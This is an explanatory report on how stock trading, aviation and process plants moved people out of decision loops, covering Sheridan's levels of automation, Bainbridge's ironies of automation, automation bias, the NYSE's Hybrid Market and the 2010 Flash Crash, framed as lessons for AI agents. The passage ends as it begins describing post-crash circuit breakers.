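# How trading, aviation and process control took humans out of the decision loop, and what that predicts for AI agents

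## What a decision loop is and how people leave it

A decision loop is the repeated cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action, carries it out and registers the result. For much of the twentieth century, people did this work themselves on stock exchanges, in airline cockpits and in industrial plants. Brokers agreed each trade in person, crews navigated and managed engines by hand, and operators adjusted valves while watching gauges. Pressure to cut costs and act faster then moved much of this work to machines, and many of the people who stayed supervised equipment that mostly ran without them. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combine "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks through software tools, and their users now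 face a similar choice about which actions still need a person's approval.

### Three roles on one scale

A person paying an electricity bill can have any of three roles. A customer who must press a button before the bank sends the money is a *human in the loop*, because nothing takes effect until a person acts or approves. A customer who has agreed to automatic payments and gets a few days' notice of each amount has *supervisory control*, which many writers call being "on the loop". The payment goes ahead by itself, but the customer can watch and cancel it. A customer who learns of the payment only from the statement was *out of the loop*, because no person could affect that payment before it took effect. Even then, the customer chose the arrangement and may have set a limit on what the company can take.

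These roles have no sharp boundaries between them. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and proposed what became known as the levels of automation. In his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that the scale was a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The table paraphrases the ten levels as later writers usually reproduce them. Its right-hand column matches them to the three roles, which is a simplification.

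| Level | What the machine does | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | In the loop |
| 2 | Lists the possible actions | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one action | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out the recommended action if a person approves | In the loop, through an approval step |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Supervisory control |
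| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | Out of the loop for that action, though able to supervise later ones |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only on request | Out of the loop, unless the person asks in time to affect later actions |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only when its program calls for it | Out of the loop, with supervision dependent on the program |
| 10 | Selects and carries out actions without reference to any person | Out of the loop |

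The seemingly small step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the person isn't paying attention. The action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

Level 7 is harder to classify because it depends on how much counts as one "decision". A pilot can't veto each of an autopilot's many small control movements, but can still supervise the heading and altitude they are meant to achieve. Critics complained that the scale didn't help designers choose a level. Sheridan replies in his book that the scale in the original report was never meant to. The histories that follow use it descriptively, to compare how far each industry moved and at which point a person lost the veto.

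### The time budget

A veto takes time. The person has to notice that something is happening, understand it well enough to object, and act on the objection, all before the decision takes effect:

*time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to act*

When the inequality fails, the person has no veto, even if the procedure manual assigns one. A designer can restore the veto by making the machine wait, as at level 5, but somebody then bears the consequences of the delay. In trading, the price moves while the order waits, and an aircraft keeps flying while its automation waits.

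The time a person has to respond differs greatly among the three industries. A modern exchange's computers can match a buy order with a sell order in well under a thousandth of a second, whereas a person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on, and training cannot close that gap. A collision warning in a cockpit leaves the crew some tens of seconds at most, which is enough for a practised response but not for working out an unfamiliar fault. An alarm in a process plant often leaves minutes and sometimes far longer, so an operator may have time to investigate unless many other alarms are sounding.

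In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge derived design rules from these differences. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Manual shutdown is workable if the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response "whatever the investment needed". If engineers cannot provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, she concluded, the process should not be built. When failures develop somewhat more slowly, operators can buy time with responses they have practiced on a realistic simulator until they can perform them without thinking. If the response takes more separate actions than a person can complete in the time available, the machine has to do some of them.

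A high volume of items can leave people too little time to decide, just as speed can. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per item can examine 120 items an hour. At 1,000 items an hour, the same reviewer has 3.6 seconds for each. That is too little time to understand an item, even though the approval step remains and an organisation chart would still show a human in the loop.

### Bainbridge's ironies

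Bainbridge mainly argues that automation increases the right-hand side of the inequality. She wrote mostly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Designers who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient automate everything they can specify, which leaves the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Those tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

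Taking over a process requires skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it swing around the target. An operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, so they need more than ordinary skill. Their knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall what they use often. They come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching does not replace that. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would have no chance to acquire.

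The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge observed that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in response to an alarm gets no such preparation and must act on minimal information. This is a *handback*, the return of control from automation to a person, often at short notice.

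Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone must then notice if the alarm system fails. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an article on lessons from aviation for AI design, gives the example of China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985. Reliance on the Boeing 747's autopilot during an engine failure contributed to the pilot's disorientation, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet towards the ocean.

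Even an operator who never tired could not check in real time whether the computer was applying its rules correctly, because companies install computers to make certain decisions faster than a person can, on more variables and by more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge asked, if the computer is there because human judgement was inadequate to the task, whose decision should prevail when the operator's and the computer's differ. A person could check every step only if the computer worked more slowly and by a method the person could follow, which would give up part of what the company paid for.

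She concluded that automation leaves the operator with a job that only someone in active control could do. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. That training budget is also the hardest for a manager to defend when a plant has run for three years without manual intervention.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument built on other people's studies, and Bainbridge did not claim that automation makes systems worse overall. Some of the research she reviewed found benefits from automation. In one pair of experiments, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. In other research, pilots dealing with an emergency in the aircraft itself reported planning further ahead with the autopilot on, apparently because it freed them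 to think. She also proposed remedies, including a short period of hands-on control in every shift and, where that was impractical, simulator practice. Her argument therefore supports the claim that if a company automates normal operation but still relies on a person when something goes wrong, it has to keep that person capable.

### Automation bias

Bainbridge's operator fails through lack of practice and attention. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, affects even people who are alert and looking at the right screen. They may miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them to it, or follow a recommendation that other available evidence contradicts.

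Dratsch and colleagues measured the second form among radiologists, and the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies their experiment as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading mammogram findings. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

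Experience helped a lot, yet even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases in which the machine's suggestion was wrong. The figures do not carry over directly to hospitals, because the study used no real AI product and the researchers chose an error rate of 30% for the later cases. The comparison within each reader is still strong evidence that a wrong suggestion can worsen the judgement of qualified people who are looking at the image.

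Aviation research had found the first form earlier. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues put 80 students in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. Those who relied on the instruments alone responded far more reliably, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a study from the same line of work, compared identical events with and without an aid and traced the missed responses to the aid's presence. It also found that the aid modestly improved performance on events where it did not err. A company trying out such a tool would see that improvement every day but the missed responses only occasionally.

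### Losing a decision and losing the system

Taking a person out of a single decision can leave the system under human control. The customer with automatic payments approves none of them, but can set a ceiling, read the statements, recover a wrong payment and cancel the arrangement. In industry, people can choose when a machine may run, stop it, and set an *automatic limit*, a check that a machine enforces on actions beyond a preset bound with no human judgement at that moment. On the 1978 scale, more automation appears to mean less human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) instead plots the two on separate axes and argues that designers should seek high levels of both.

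A person may also approve every decision but control very little, because the items arrive too fast or because in practice the person follows the machine's recommendation. That person can still take the blame. According to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Counting approval steps is therefore a poor way to measure oversight, and it is more informative to ask what a person could have changed, and by when.

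To control a machine at the level of the system, someone must set the limits before they are needed and understand the machine well enough to set them sensibly. A stop button is useful only if stopping leads to a *safe state*, a condition in which the system can be left without causing harm. Shutting down puts many plants in a safe state but would not do so for an aircraft in flight, which is why Bainbridge treated the aircraft as something a crew or a machine must stabilise.

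### The question and the cases

Commercial pressure may lead firms to remove human oversight, but it may also lead them to pay for ways to control their machines. A firm that keeps a person in the loop pays wages and loses time, so it may lose business to a rival that does not. On this view, competition removes people and the rest of society bears the harm from accidents. But buyers, insurers and regulators may refuse machines that nobody can control, which would give firms a commercial reason to pay for limits, alarms and shutdown systems. Both effects can occur in one industry at different times. The useful evidence in each case is therefore why the human was removed, what control replaced them, who paid for it, and whether it arrived before or after a disaster.

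That evidence comes from seven industrial cases. Three are from trading: the New York Stock Exchange's move from floor traders to automatic matching, the Flash Crash of 2010, and Knight Capital's loss in 2012. Two are from aviation, where airlines cut the cockpit crew from five people to two and Boeing later added automation to the 737 MAX without telling pilots. The last two are from process plants, where fewer operators came to watch more equipment from control rooms, and separate safety systems shut a plant down without them. Together the cases cover all three time budgets and include both failures that lost money and failures that killed people.

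These cases are not a random sample. Public inquiries mostly follow disasters, so well-documented cases will tend to overstate how often controls are introduced late. The longer histories of the trading floor, the cockpit and the control room partly offset this because they cover decades in which most working days ended without an accident.

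## The New York Stock Exchange: from floor traders to automatic matching

Until October 2006, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled most of the trading in its listed shares. Three years later, the exchange's computers filled a typical small order in under a second, and other venues handled about three-quarters of the volume in those shares. Electronic competitors and a change in regulation drove the shift.

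### A trade on the floor

An investor who wanted to buy shares sent the order to a floor broker, an exchange member who acts as an agent for clients. The broker took it to the specialist, who was responsible for keeping an orderly market in that stock. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020) describes how brokers look for the best available price by dealing with the specialist's modern successor or bidding against one another.

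The specialist maintained the quotation, which was the highest price any buyer was offering (the bid) and the lowest price any seller would accept (the offer). A broker could accept the offer, bid slightly more than the other buyers, or wait. Once two sides agreed, the specialist executed the trade by hand, and the specialist or another broker could still step in at that point with a better price. The quotation was *manual*, meaning that every trade against it had to go through a person.

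*The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) reviews research on how these face-to-face dealings restrained traders. A broker who used private information against a specialist could expect worse treatment the next day. When the NYSE broke up working relationships by moving stocks to different places on the floor, trading costs rose and took about three months to return to their old level. Floor traders could also profit at the expense of customers who were not in the room, because the traders could see what others wanted to do and act last.

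The New York Stock Exchange automated price quotations and order delivery before it automated trading itself. In 1931, clerks posted around 35,000 stock quotations a day, according to the NYSE's own history, and an automated system replaced their department in 1960. The exchange began delivering orders electronically in 1976, starting with orders for 100 shares. From 2000, it let computers execute some orders without the specialist, who ran the manual auction. These orders had to state a price and could not exceed 1,099 shares, and the same owner had to wait 30 seconds before placing another. By June 2006, floor traders accounted for slightly more than 20% of the exchange's volume, down from 70% in 1990–91. Most orders by then arrived electronically, but the specialist's auction was still the default way to execute them.

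### Matching by price and time

An electronic exchange replaces the conversation with a list and a rule. The list is the *order book*, which holds every order that has not yet found a counterpart. The rule in its standard form ranks orders by price first and by time of arrival second. Suppose the book for one stock contains these five orders:

| Order | Side | Price | Shares | Time of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
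| C | Sell | $20.04 | 500 | 9:58:10 |
| B | Sell | $20.02 | 200 | 9:59:40 |
| A | Sell | $20.02 | 300 | 9:59:15 |
| D | Buy | $20.00 | 400 | 9:59:05 |
| E | Buy | $19.99 | 600 | 9:57:30 |

Nothing trades yet, because the most any buyer will pay is $20.00 and the least any seller will accept is $20.02. The two-cent gap is the *bid-ask spread*, the cost of buying a share and immediately selling it again.

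At 10:00:00 an order arrives to buy 600 shares at no more than $20.04. The computer compares that limit with the lowest selling price, $20.02, and finds a match. Sell orders A and B are both at that price, and A arrived first, so the buyer gets all 300 of A's shares and then all 200 of B's. Order C arrived before both but has a higher price, so the buyer gets only the last 100 shares from C, at $20.04. The buyer has paid an average of about $20.023 per share. Order C still has 400 shares for sale, and the spread has widened to four cents.

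If the buyer had set a limit of $20.03, the computer would have stopped after 500 shares. The order for the last 100 would have stayed in the book as the new best bid, and the buyer could have cancelled it until a seller arrived.

Nobody approves these matches. The investor learns of the trade afterwards, which corresponds to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The investor exercises judgement earlier, by setting a price limit that applies automatically to that one purchase. A market order, which has no stated price, lacks this protection and keeps taking the next best price until it is complete.

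The NYSE's one exception to strict time order is its "parity" rule, which lets floor brokers trade ahead of electronic orders that arrived earlier. The floor therefore keeps some of its old advantage in the automated system.

### Competitors, Regulation NMS and the Hybrid Market

By the time the NYSE automated, shares listed on Nasdaq, its main competitor, had traded electronically at many venues for more than a decade. A rule restricting *trade-throughs* had protected the NYSE's floor from the same competition. A trade-through occurs when one venue executes a trade at a worse price than another venue is displaying. Regulators wanted to make sure that investors who posted good prices would not be passed over. If the NYSE displayed shares for sale at $20.02, a faster competitor could not sell at $20.03, even to a customer willing to pay the extra cent to avoid waiting for a specialist.

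In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules for trading across competing venues. Its Rule 611 protected only quotations that a computer could execute against automatically. The SEC (2010) later wrote that the loss of protection for manual quotations was an important reason the NYSE automated, and that nearly everyone who commented on the old protection had thought it seriously outdated.

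The SEC withdrew a privilege that had let the NYSE remain slow, but did not order it to remove people. An exchange that kept its quotations manual now risked having trades bypass it. Hendershott and Moulton list the protection of fast quotations as one of the NYSE's three stated reasons for automating. The other two were that customers wanted a choice between speed and the chance of a better price in the auction, and that a more automated system could handle growing volume more efficiently.

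The exchange called the result the Hybrid Market. It expanded automatic execution, the main change, stock by stock between 6 October 2006 and 24 January 2007. The size limit rose from 1,099 shares to one million. The exchange also removed the 30-second restriction, allowed an order to execute at several prices in succession, as in the example above, and made automatic execution the default. Specialists could use their own algorithms to trade with incoming orders. People still ran the opening and closing auctions, which set the first and last prices of the day.

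The NYSE also built in a way to return trading to human control. Each stock had *Liquidity Replenishment Points*, price bounds that switched off automatic execution when the price moved quickly and returned the stock to the specialist's auction (a handback, in this report's terms). The NYSE introduced these bounds together with the automation they were meant to restrain, and traders who wanted speed had to wait when the bounds were triggered. Just after the launch, automatic execution was available 98.9% of the time. In February 2007, within weeks of completing the rollout, the exchange loosened the bounds.

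The SEC's figures for NYSE-listed stocks show how much trading changed in under five years:

| Measure | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's average time to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| NYSE's share of volume in its own listings | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| Shares traded per day, all venues | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion (January–October) |
| Trades per day, all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million (January–October) |
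| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares (January–October) |

Total trading volume nearly tripled between 2005 and 2009 as the NYSE's market share fell. Multiplying the exchange's share by total volume gives roughly 1.7 billion shares a day in 2005 and 1.5 billion in 2009, so the NYSE appears to have kept most of its business but missed nearly all of the growth. Figures for only two dates are not enough to determine how much of its share the exchange lost before the Hybrid Market began, and therefore whether automating earlier would have preserved that share.

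The number of trades makes a return to manual execution hard to imagine. Over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, 22.1 million trades come to more than 900 a second, compared with about 120 in 2005. Some of that increase came from traders splitting large orders into small ones, which Hendershott and Moulton note works better when execution is fast. Automation therefore helped create a workload that only machines could handle. The SEC cautioned that its figures were not meant to show whether long-term investors were better or worse off.

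On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 611 (Mondaq, *The SEC Takes Aim At The Trade-Through Rule*, 2026). The commission had adopted the rule by three votes to two, and Paul Atkins, one of the two dissenters, is now its chair. One complaint is that the rule made it too easy to open another exchange. A new venue needs only to publish a protected quotation, and brokers must then connect to it and pay for its data (National Law Review, *The SEC is Through with the Trade-Through Rule*, 2026). An SEC official expects the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027 (Gayed, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, 2026). Rescission would remove protection from automated quotations and leave manual ones still unprotected.

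### What the faster market did to prices

The NYSE introduced the Hybrid Market in stages, which helped researchers separate its effects from other changes in the market. In their 2007 draft, Hendershott and Moulton paired 500 NYSE stocks with 500 Nasdaq stocks of similar price and company size. They then used a *difference-in-differences* comparison, subtracting the change in the Nasdaq stocks from the change in the NYSE stocks over the same period. The result is an estimate of the new system's effect, provided that nothing else affected the two groups differently.

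*Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) found that execution time for market orders fell from 10 seconds to less than one, and that bid-ask spreads widened. The spreads widened because of *adverse selection*, the risk of trading with someone who knows more. A seller who leaves an offer in the book may lose out if news arrives and a fast buyer takes the shares before the seller can change the price. Sellers protect themselves by asking for more, and buyers by bidding less, which widens the spread. The study also found that prices followed the underlying value of the shares more closely.

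The finding that trading costs rose is firmer than the finding that prices became more efficient. The 2007 draft also reported higher costs, but it found an increase in temporary price swings where the published version found greater efficiency. The draft suggested that costs rose partly because floor traders were cooperating less, since spreads and adverse selection increased significantly even for trades made entirely on the floor.

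Other evidence suggests that automation made trading cheaper. Trading costs on the NYSE fell from 1999 to 2007, while the floor's share of volume shrank, though Hendershott and Moulton warn that much else changed then. They also cite a study by Easley, Hendershott and Ramadorai of an earlier technological change at the NYSE that reduced the speed advantage of people on the floor. That study found evidence of higher share prices and higher liquidity, meaning that investors could trade more easily without moving the price. Computer access may well have helped outside investors while weakening the relationships that had kept floor traders' own dealings cheap. Whether a particular step in automation lowered costs would then depend on which effect was larger.

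### The closed floor of 2020

On 23 March 2020 the NYSE closed its trading floor after two people there tested positive for COVID-19, but electronic trading continued. This was the first time the exchange had run without its floor, because earlier closures, such as those for Hurricane Sandy and the attacks of 11 September 2001, had stopped all trading there. Floor brokers could not execute trades, while the *designated market makers*, the firms that had succeeded the specialists, carried on remotely. The floor reopened on 26 May with a fraction of its former staff.

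*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compares NYSE stocks with Nasdaq stocks before and after the closure, again by difference-in-differences. Nasdaq had no trading floor, so its stocks showed how the pandemic was affecting trading in general. Without the floor, NYSE stocks had higher spreads and larger pricing errors, which are temporary departures from a stock's estimated underlying value. The University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) puts the increase in pricing errors at 2–6%, which is modest but affects a large amount of money on an exchange of this size.

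The study also used differences between two partial reopenings of the floor to investigate why people mattered. It concluded that meeting in person helps pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. In the university's account, Roesch gave a second reason, which is that clients can improve the result by giving a broker some latitude. The study is the strongest evidence in the NYSE's history that people still added something after machines had taken over nearly all of the matching.

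Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, used the same closure and also compared the NYSE with Nasdaq, but studied the closing auction, which gathers buy and sell orders and executes them at 4:00 pm at a single price. Investment funds use that price to value their holdings, and index funds often have to trade at it.

Floor brokers had special rights in the closing auction. Ordinary closing orders had to arrive by 3:50 pm, and investors could not normally change them afterwards, but floor brokers could enter, change or cancel *D-Orders* (discretionary orders) until ten seconds before the close. The NYSE published a running estimate of the closing price from 3:45 pm but left D-Orders out of it until 3:55 pm. Until then, investors who relied on the estimate could not see orders that made up about a third of the auction.

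With the floor closed, the estimates became much better. The share of the final volume already matched just before 3:55 pm rose from about 56% to about 84%, and the gap between the estimated and final price shrank by more than one percentage point relative to Nasdaq. After the floor reopened, the share of volume matched early fell back to its old level, so the pandemic itself probably did not cause the improvement.

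Much of this gain came from when orders arrived. D-Orders disappeared during the closure, and investors sent more ordinary orders before the 3:50 pm deadline, so the published estimate covered more of the auction. This made the auction more transparent, but it is a weak test of brokers' judgement.

The evidence on the closing price is less clear. In the 2020 draft, the jump from the last market price to the closing price grew by about 0.04 percentage points on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq during the closure. A jump can be a mistake or reflect real news, so Hu and Murphy checked whether prices moved back by the next morning. The closure made no statistically significant difference to these reversals. The version of *Vestigial Tails?* later published in *Management Science* makes a stronger claim, citing the closure as evidence that late orders through brokers make closing prices less efficient.

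According to extracts in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, an early draft of the Brogaard study found that the floor's benefits were strongest around the opening and closing auctions, where trading is most complex and least routine. The two studies therefore can't be reconciled by saying that people help during the day and do harm at the close. They disagree about the close, but they measured different things there. Brogaard and colleagues looked at the cost of trading and errors in traded prices, whereas the clearest improvements in Hu and Murphy's study were in the information that the exchange published before the close.

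The closure also ended conversations on the floor, which could carry useful information, and at the same time suspended a privilege that kept information from other investors. Hu and Murphy suggest that the two results may be linked, because the brokers' rights at the close may partly subsidise market-making firms with floor operations, which have to keep spreads narrow during the day. Investors could then benefit from narrower spreads during the day but pay for them at the close.

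Neither design can fully remove the effect of the pandemic. Both use Nasdaq for comparison, and Hu and Murphy note that many NYSE-listed companies faced supply disruptions that Nasdaq's technology firms largely escaped. The exchanges also had a commercial stake in the answer. The NYSE's researchers reported wider spreads after the closure, while Nasdaq's chief economist, Mackintosh (2020), questioned whether the NYSE's floor staff calmed volatile markets at all.

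### The people who remain

The number of floor brokers fell from about 2,000 a few decades ago to a few hundred just before the 2020 closure, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those who stayed work mainly around the auctions. They take instructions from clients, watch demand develop and adjust D-Orders in the last minutes of the day. Since 2019 these orders have entered the system electronically, although brokers still handle them. Designated market makers also keep employees on the floor, but most of their trading is electronic, and the exchange's rules require them to use algorithms to maintain quotations during the day.

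The floor's share of the closing auction has grown even though its workforce has shrunk. Hu and Murphy put D-Orders at about 35% of closing volume in 2018. In October 2026 the exchange, which was promoting a paper on the value of its floor, claimed that orders submitted through floor brokers made up more than half of the auction (NYSE, 2026). This does not show that a person weighed each order carefully, since a few hundred brokers can pass on a very large number of electronic instructions.

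Customers can pay more than twice as much in fees for D-Orders as for ordinary closing orders, and Hu and Murphy estimate that D-Order fees brought the NYSE between $52 million and $101 million in 2018. This revenue gives the exchange a commercial reason to keep people in the process, which we would not expect if competition simply removed them. But customers are partly paying for a later deadline, which the rules give only to brokers. The fees would be better evidence of demand for human judgement if every investor could use the same deadline electronically.

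Away from the floor, trading firms' computers send and cancel more orders than any staff could review. On 5 November 2026 the exchange handled a record 1.166 trillion electronic messages, with processing times below 30 millionths of a second, according to the NYSE (2026). People at these firms still choose the strategies and set the limits, but at that speed any check on a single order has to be automatic. The SEC proposed a rule on such checks for brokers in January 2010.

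## The Flash Crash of 2010 and the automatic trading pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, while the SEC's proposal was still pending, US share and futures prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what became known as the Flash Crash. In their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, found no evidence of a mistyped order or hacking. Most of the automated systems involved seem to have worked as their owners intended.

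### An order to sell 75,000 contracts

The sharpest early fall was in the E-Mini S&P 500 future, a contract whose value follows an index of 500 large US companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-Minis to protect against a general fall in prices. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day. The contracts traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where a computer matched orders by price and time. No firm had to keep offering to buy.

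Bad news about European government debt had already pushed prices down. At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the same company had earlier sold as many contracts by combining manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours, whereas this one took about 20 minutes.

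Volume was a poor measure of how much selling the market could absorb. If 20,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, the algorithm's sales target for the next minute would be 1,800. If traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 50,000, the target would rise to 4,500, even though no new investor was buying.

High-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold large positions, bought many of the first contracts sold. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-Minis and sold the matching shares or funds, which spread the selling to the stock market.

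By 2:45 pm the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and high-frequency traders were selling too. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. They were largely passing contracts among themselves. Other firms were withdrawing their bids, and at 2:45:28 buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

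### Five seconds without a trade

At that moment a CME program called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-Mini. The program guards against chains of *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next stop order, and so on. The exchange's computer calculated that such a chain would move the E-Mini by more than six index points, so it stopped matching orders before those sales took place.

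During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could take place. The computer then held a single-price auction, as it did at the start of each day, and went back to continuous matching. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-Mini soon began to rise.

The automatic pause halted trading for five seconds, but the recovery depended on people and their algorithms returning with new bids. A person can barely read a screen in that time, but a trading computer can reassess prices and send many orders. The auction also brought those orders together, so a large sale no longer had to go through at lower and lower prices in a nearly empty order book.

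The mutual fund company still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when the pause began, and its algorithm sold them as the price recovered, so an end to its selling can't explain why the fall stopped. It is harder to say how much the pause contributed, because nobody can observe what the market would have done without it. The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped, and the E-Mini's earlier history adds some support. The CFTC and SEC noted in their preliminary report that Stop Logic had paused the contract several times in similar conditions during the financial crisis of 2008.

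CME had built this control before the crash. It also had a commercial reason to do so, because an exchange that often cancels trades is less useful to its customers. The six-point range was CME's "no bust" range, within which it would not cancel a trade afterwards.

### Shares that traded for a penny

The pause covered the whole E-Mini market because the contract traded on only one exchange. Shares traded on many competing venues, each with its own rules, and some shares kept falling after the E-Mini had started to recover.

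Many trading firms had automatic limits that stopped their systems after an unusually large price move. The CFTC and SEC found that staff at these firms then had to judge whether the prices were real, whether the firm could bear more risk and whether exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some firms resumed with smaller or less generous bids, and others stayed out. The limits had returned control to people who needed minutes to decide, while prices changed in milliseconds.

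Each firm's limit was sensible for that firm, because a computer that keeps trading on faulty prices can lose a great deal of money, and stopping it does little harm if other firms are still trading. But the firms were watching the same prices, so many of them stopped together, and each one that stopped removed some of the bids the others were counting on. Testing any one system alone would not have revealed the danger, because the harm came from how many stopped at once.

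Orders to sell at any price then reached *stub quotes*, which were placeholder bids as low as a penny. Dealers posted them to meet a duty to quote a price and didn't expect anyone to trade at them. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets but trade like a single share, made up about 70% of the securities that fell this far.

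The preliminary report found that about 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price, and by 3:08 the E-Mini had almost returned to its price before the plunge.

The New York Stock Exchange's Liquidity Replenishment Points, price bounds introduced with its Hybrid Market, also slowed trading that afternoon. Some market participants told investigators that the bounds had made matters worse because orders went to faster venues with few bids. Others thought the slower trading had given buyers time to arrive. The preliminary report did not settle the question, but the disagreement points to a weakness of pausing only part of a market, since sellers can go elsewhere.

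### The dispute over the cause

The final report by the CFTC and SEC made the mutual fund company's order central to its account of the crash. CME Group, which owns the exchange, objected the day after publication. It pointed out that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the price reached its low. More than half of the order sold while the market was rising. CME Group also defended the order as a legitimate hedge, entered in small pieces and in a way that adapted to the market.

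These figures are compatible with the investigators' account. The seller sold 35,000 contracts before the pause and more than half of the order during the recovery, as CME Group said. Measuring the order as a share of total volume also makes it look smaller than it was, because total volume counted a contract again each time fast traders passed it among themselves.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking how each group's holdings changed. They had records of every E-Mini trade over four days, by more than 15,000 accounts. As the price fell, accounts that finished the day as clear net sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than clear net buyers bought. The mutual fund company's sales over those minutes were about equal to that gap.

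High-frequency traders could not have filled the sell order. The 16 accounts that the study put in this category never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and a larger group of slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. Arbitrageurs and similar traders took on most of the rest.

The study's best-known finding is that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour as prices fell. The statistical relationship between their holdings and the price stayed much the same as on the three previous days, while the same relationship changed for slower intermediaries. This weakens the claim that the fast traders caused the crash by abandoning their usual strategies, but it does not show that those strategies were harmless. On ordinary days, high-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of the volume bought by accepting the best available offer, but about 58% of the last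 such purchases before the price rose. They were good at trading just before the price moved, at the expense of slower traders. On 6 May they also sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price fell further.

Kirilenko and colleagues did not claim to have established causation. Their data covered only completed trades, so they could not see the bids that firms had cancelled. This is a serious gap because the market ran out of bids during the crash.

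In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and alleged that these had contributed to the imbalance. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and to spoofing, the offence of placing such orders, but his part in the crash remains disputed. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton's judgement in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit" still fits the evidence best. A large sale took place when traders were already nervous, and the way other systems responded turned a fall in prices into a collapse.

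### Limit up-limit down

Within weeks of the crash, exchanges introduced *circuit breakers*, which paused trading in an individual S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Because these rules reacted to trades that had already happened, a single mistaken trade could halt a share that had nothing wrong with it.

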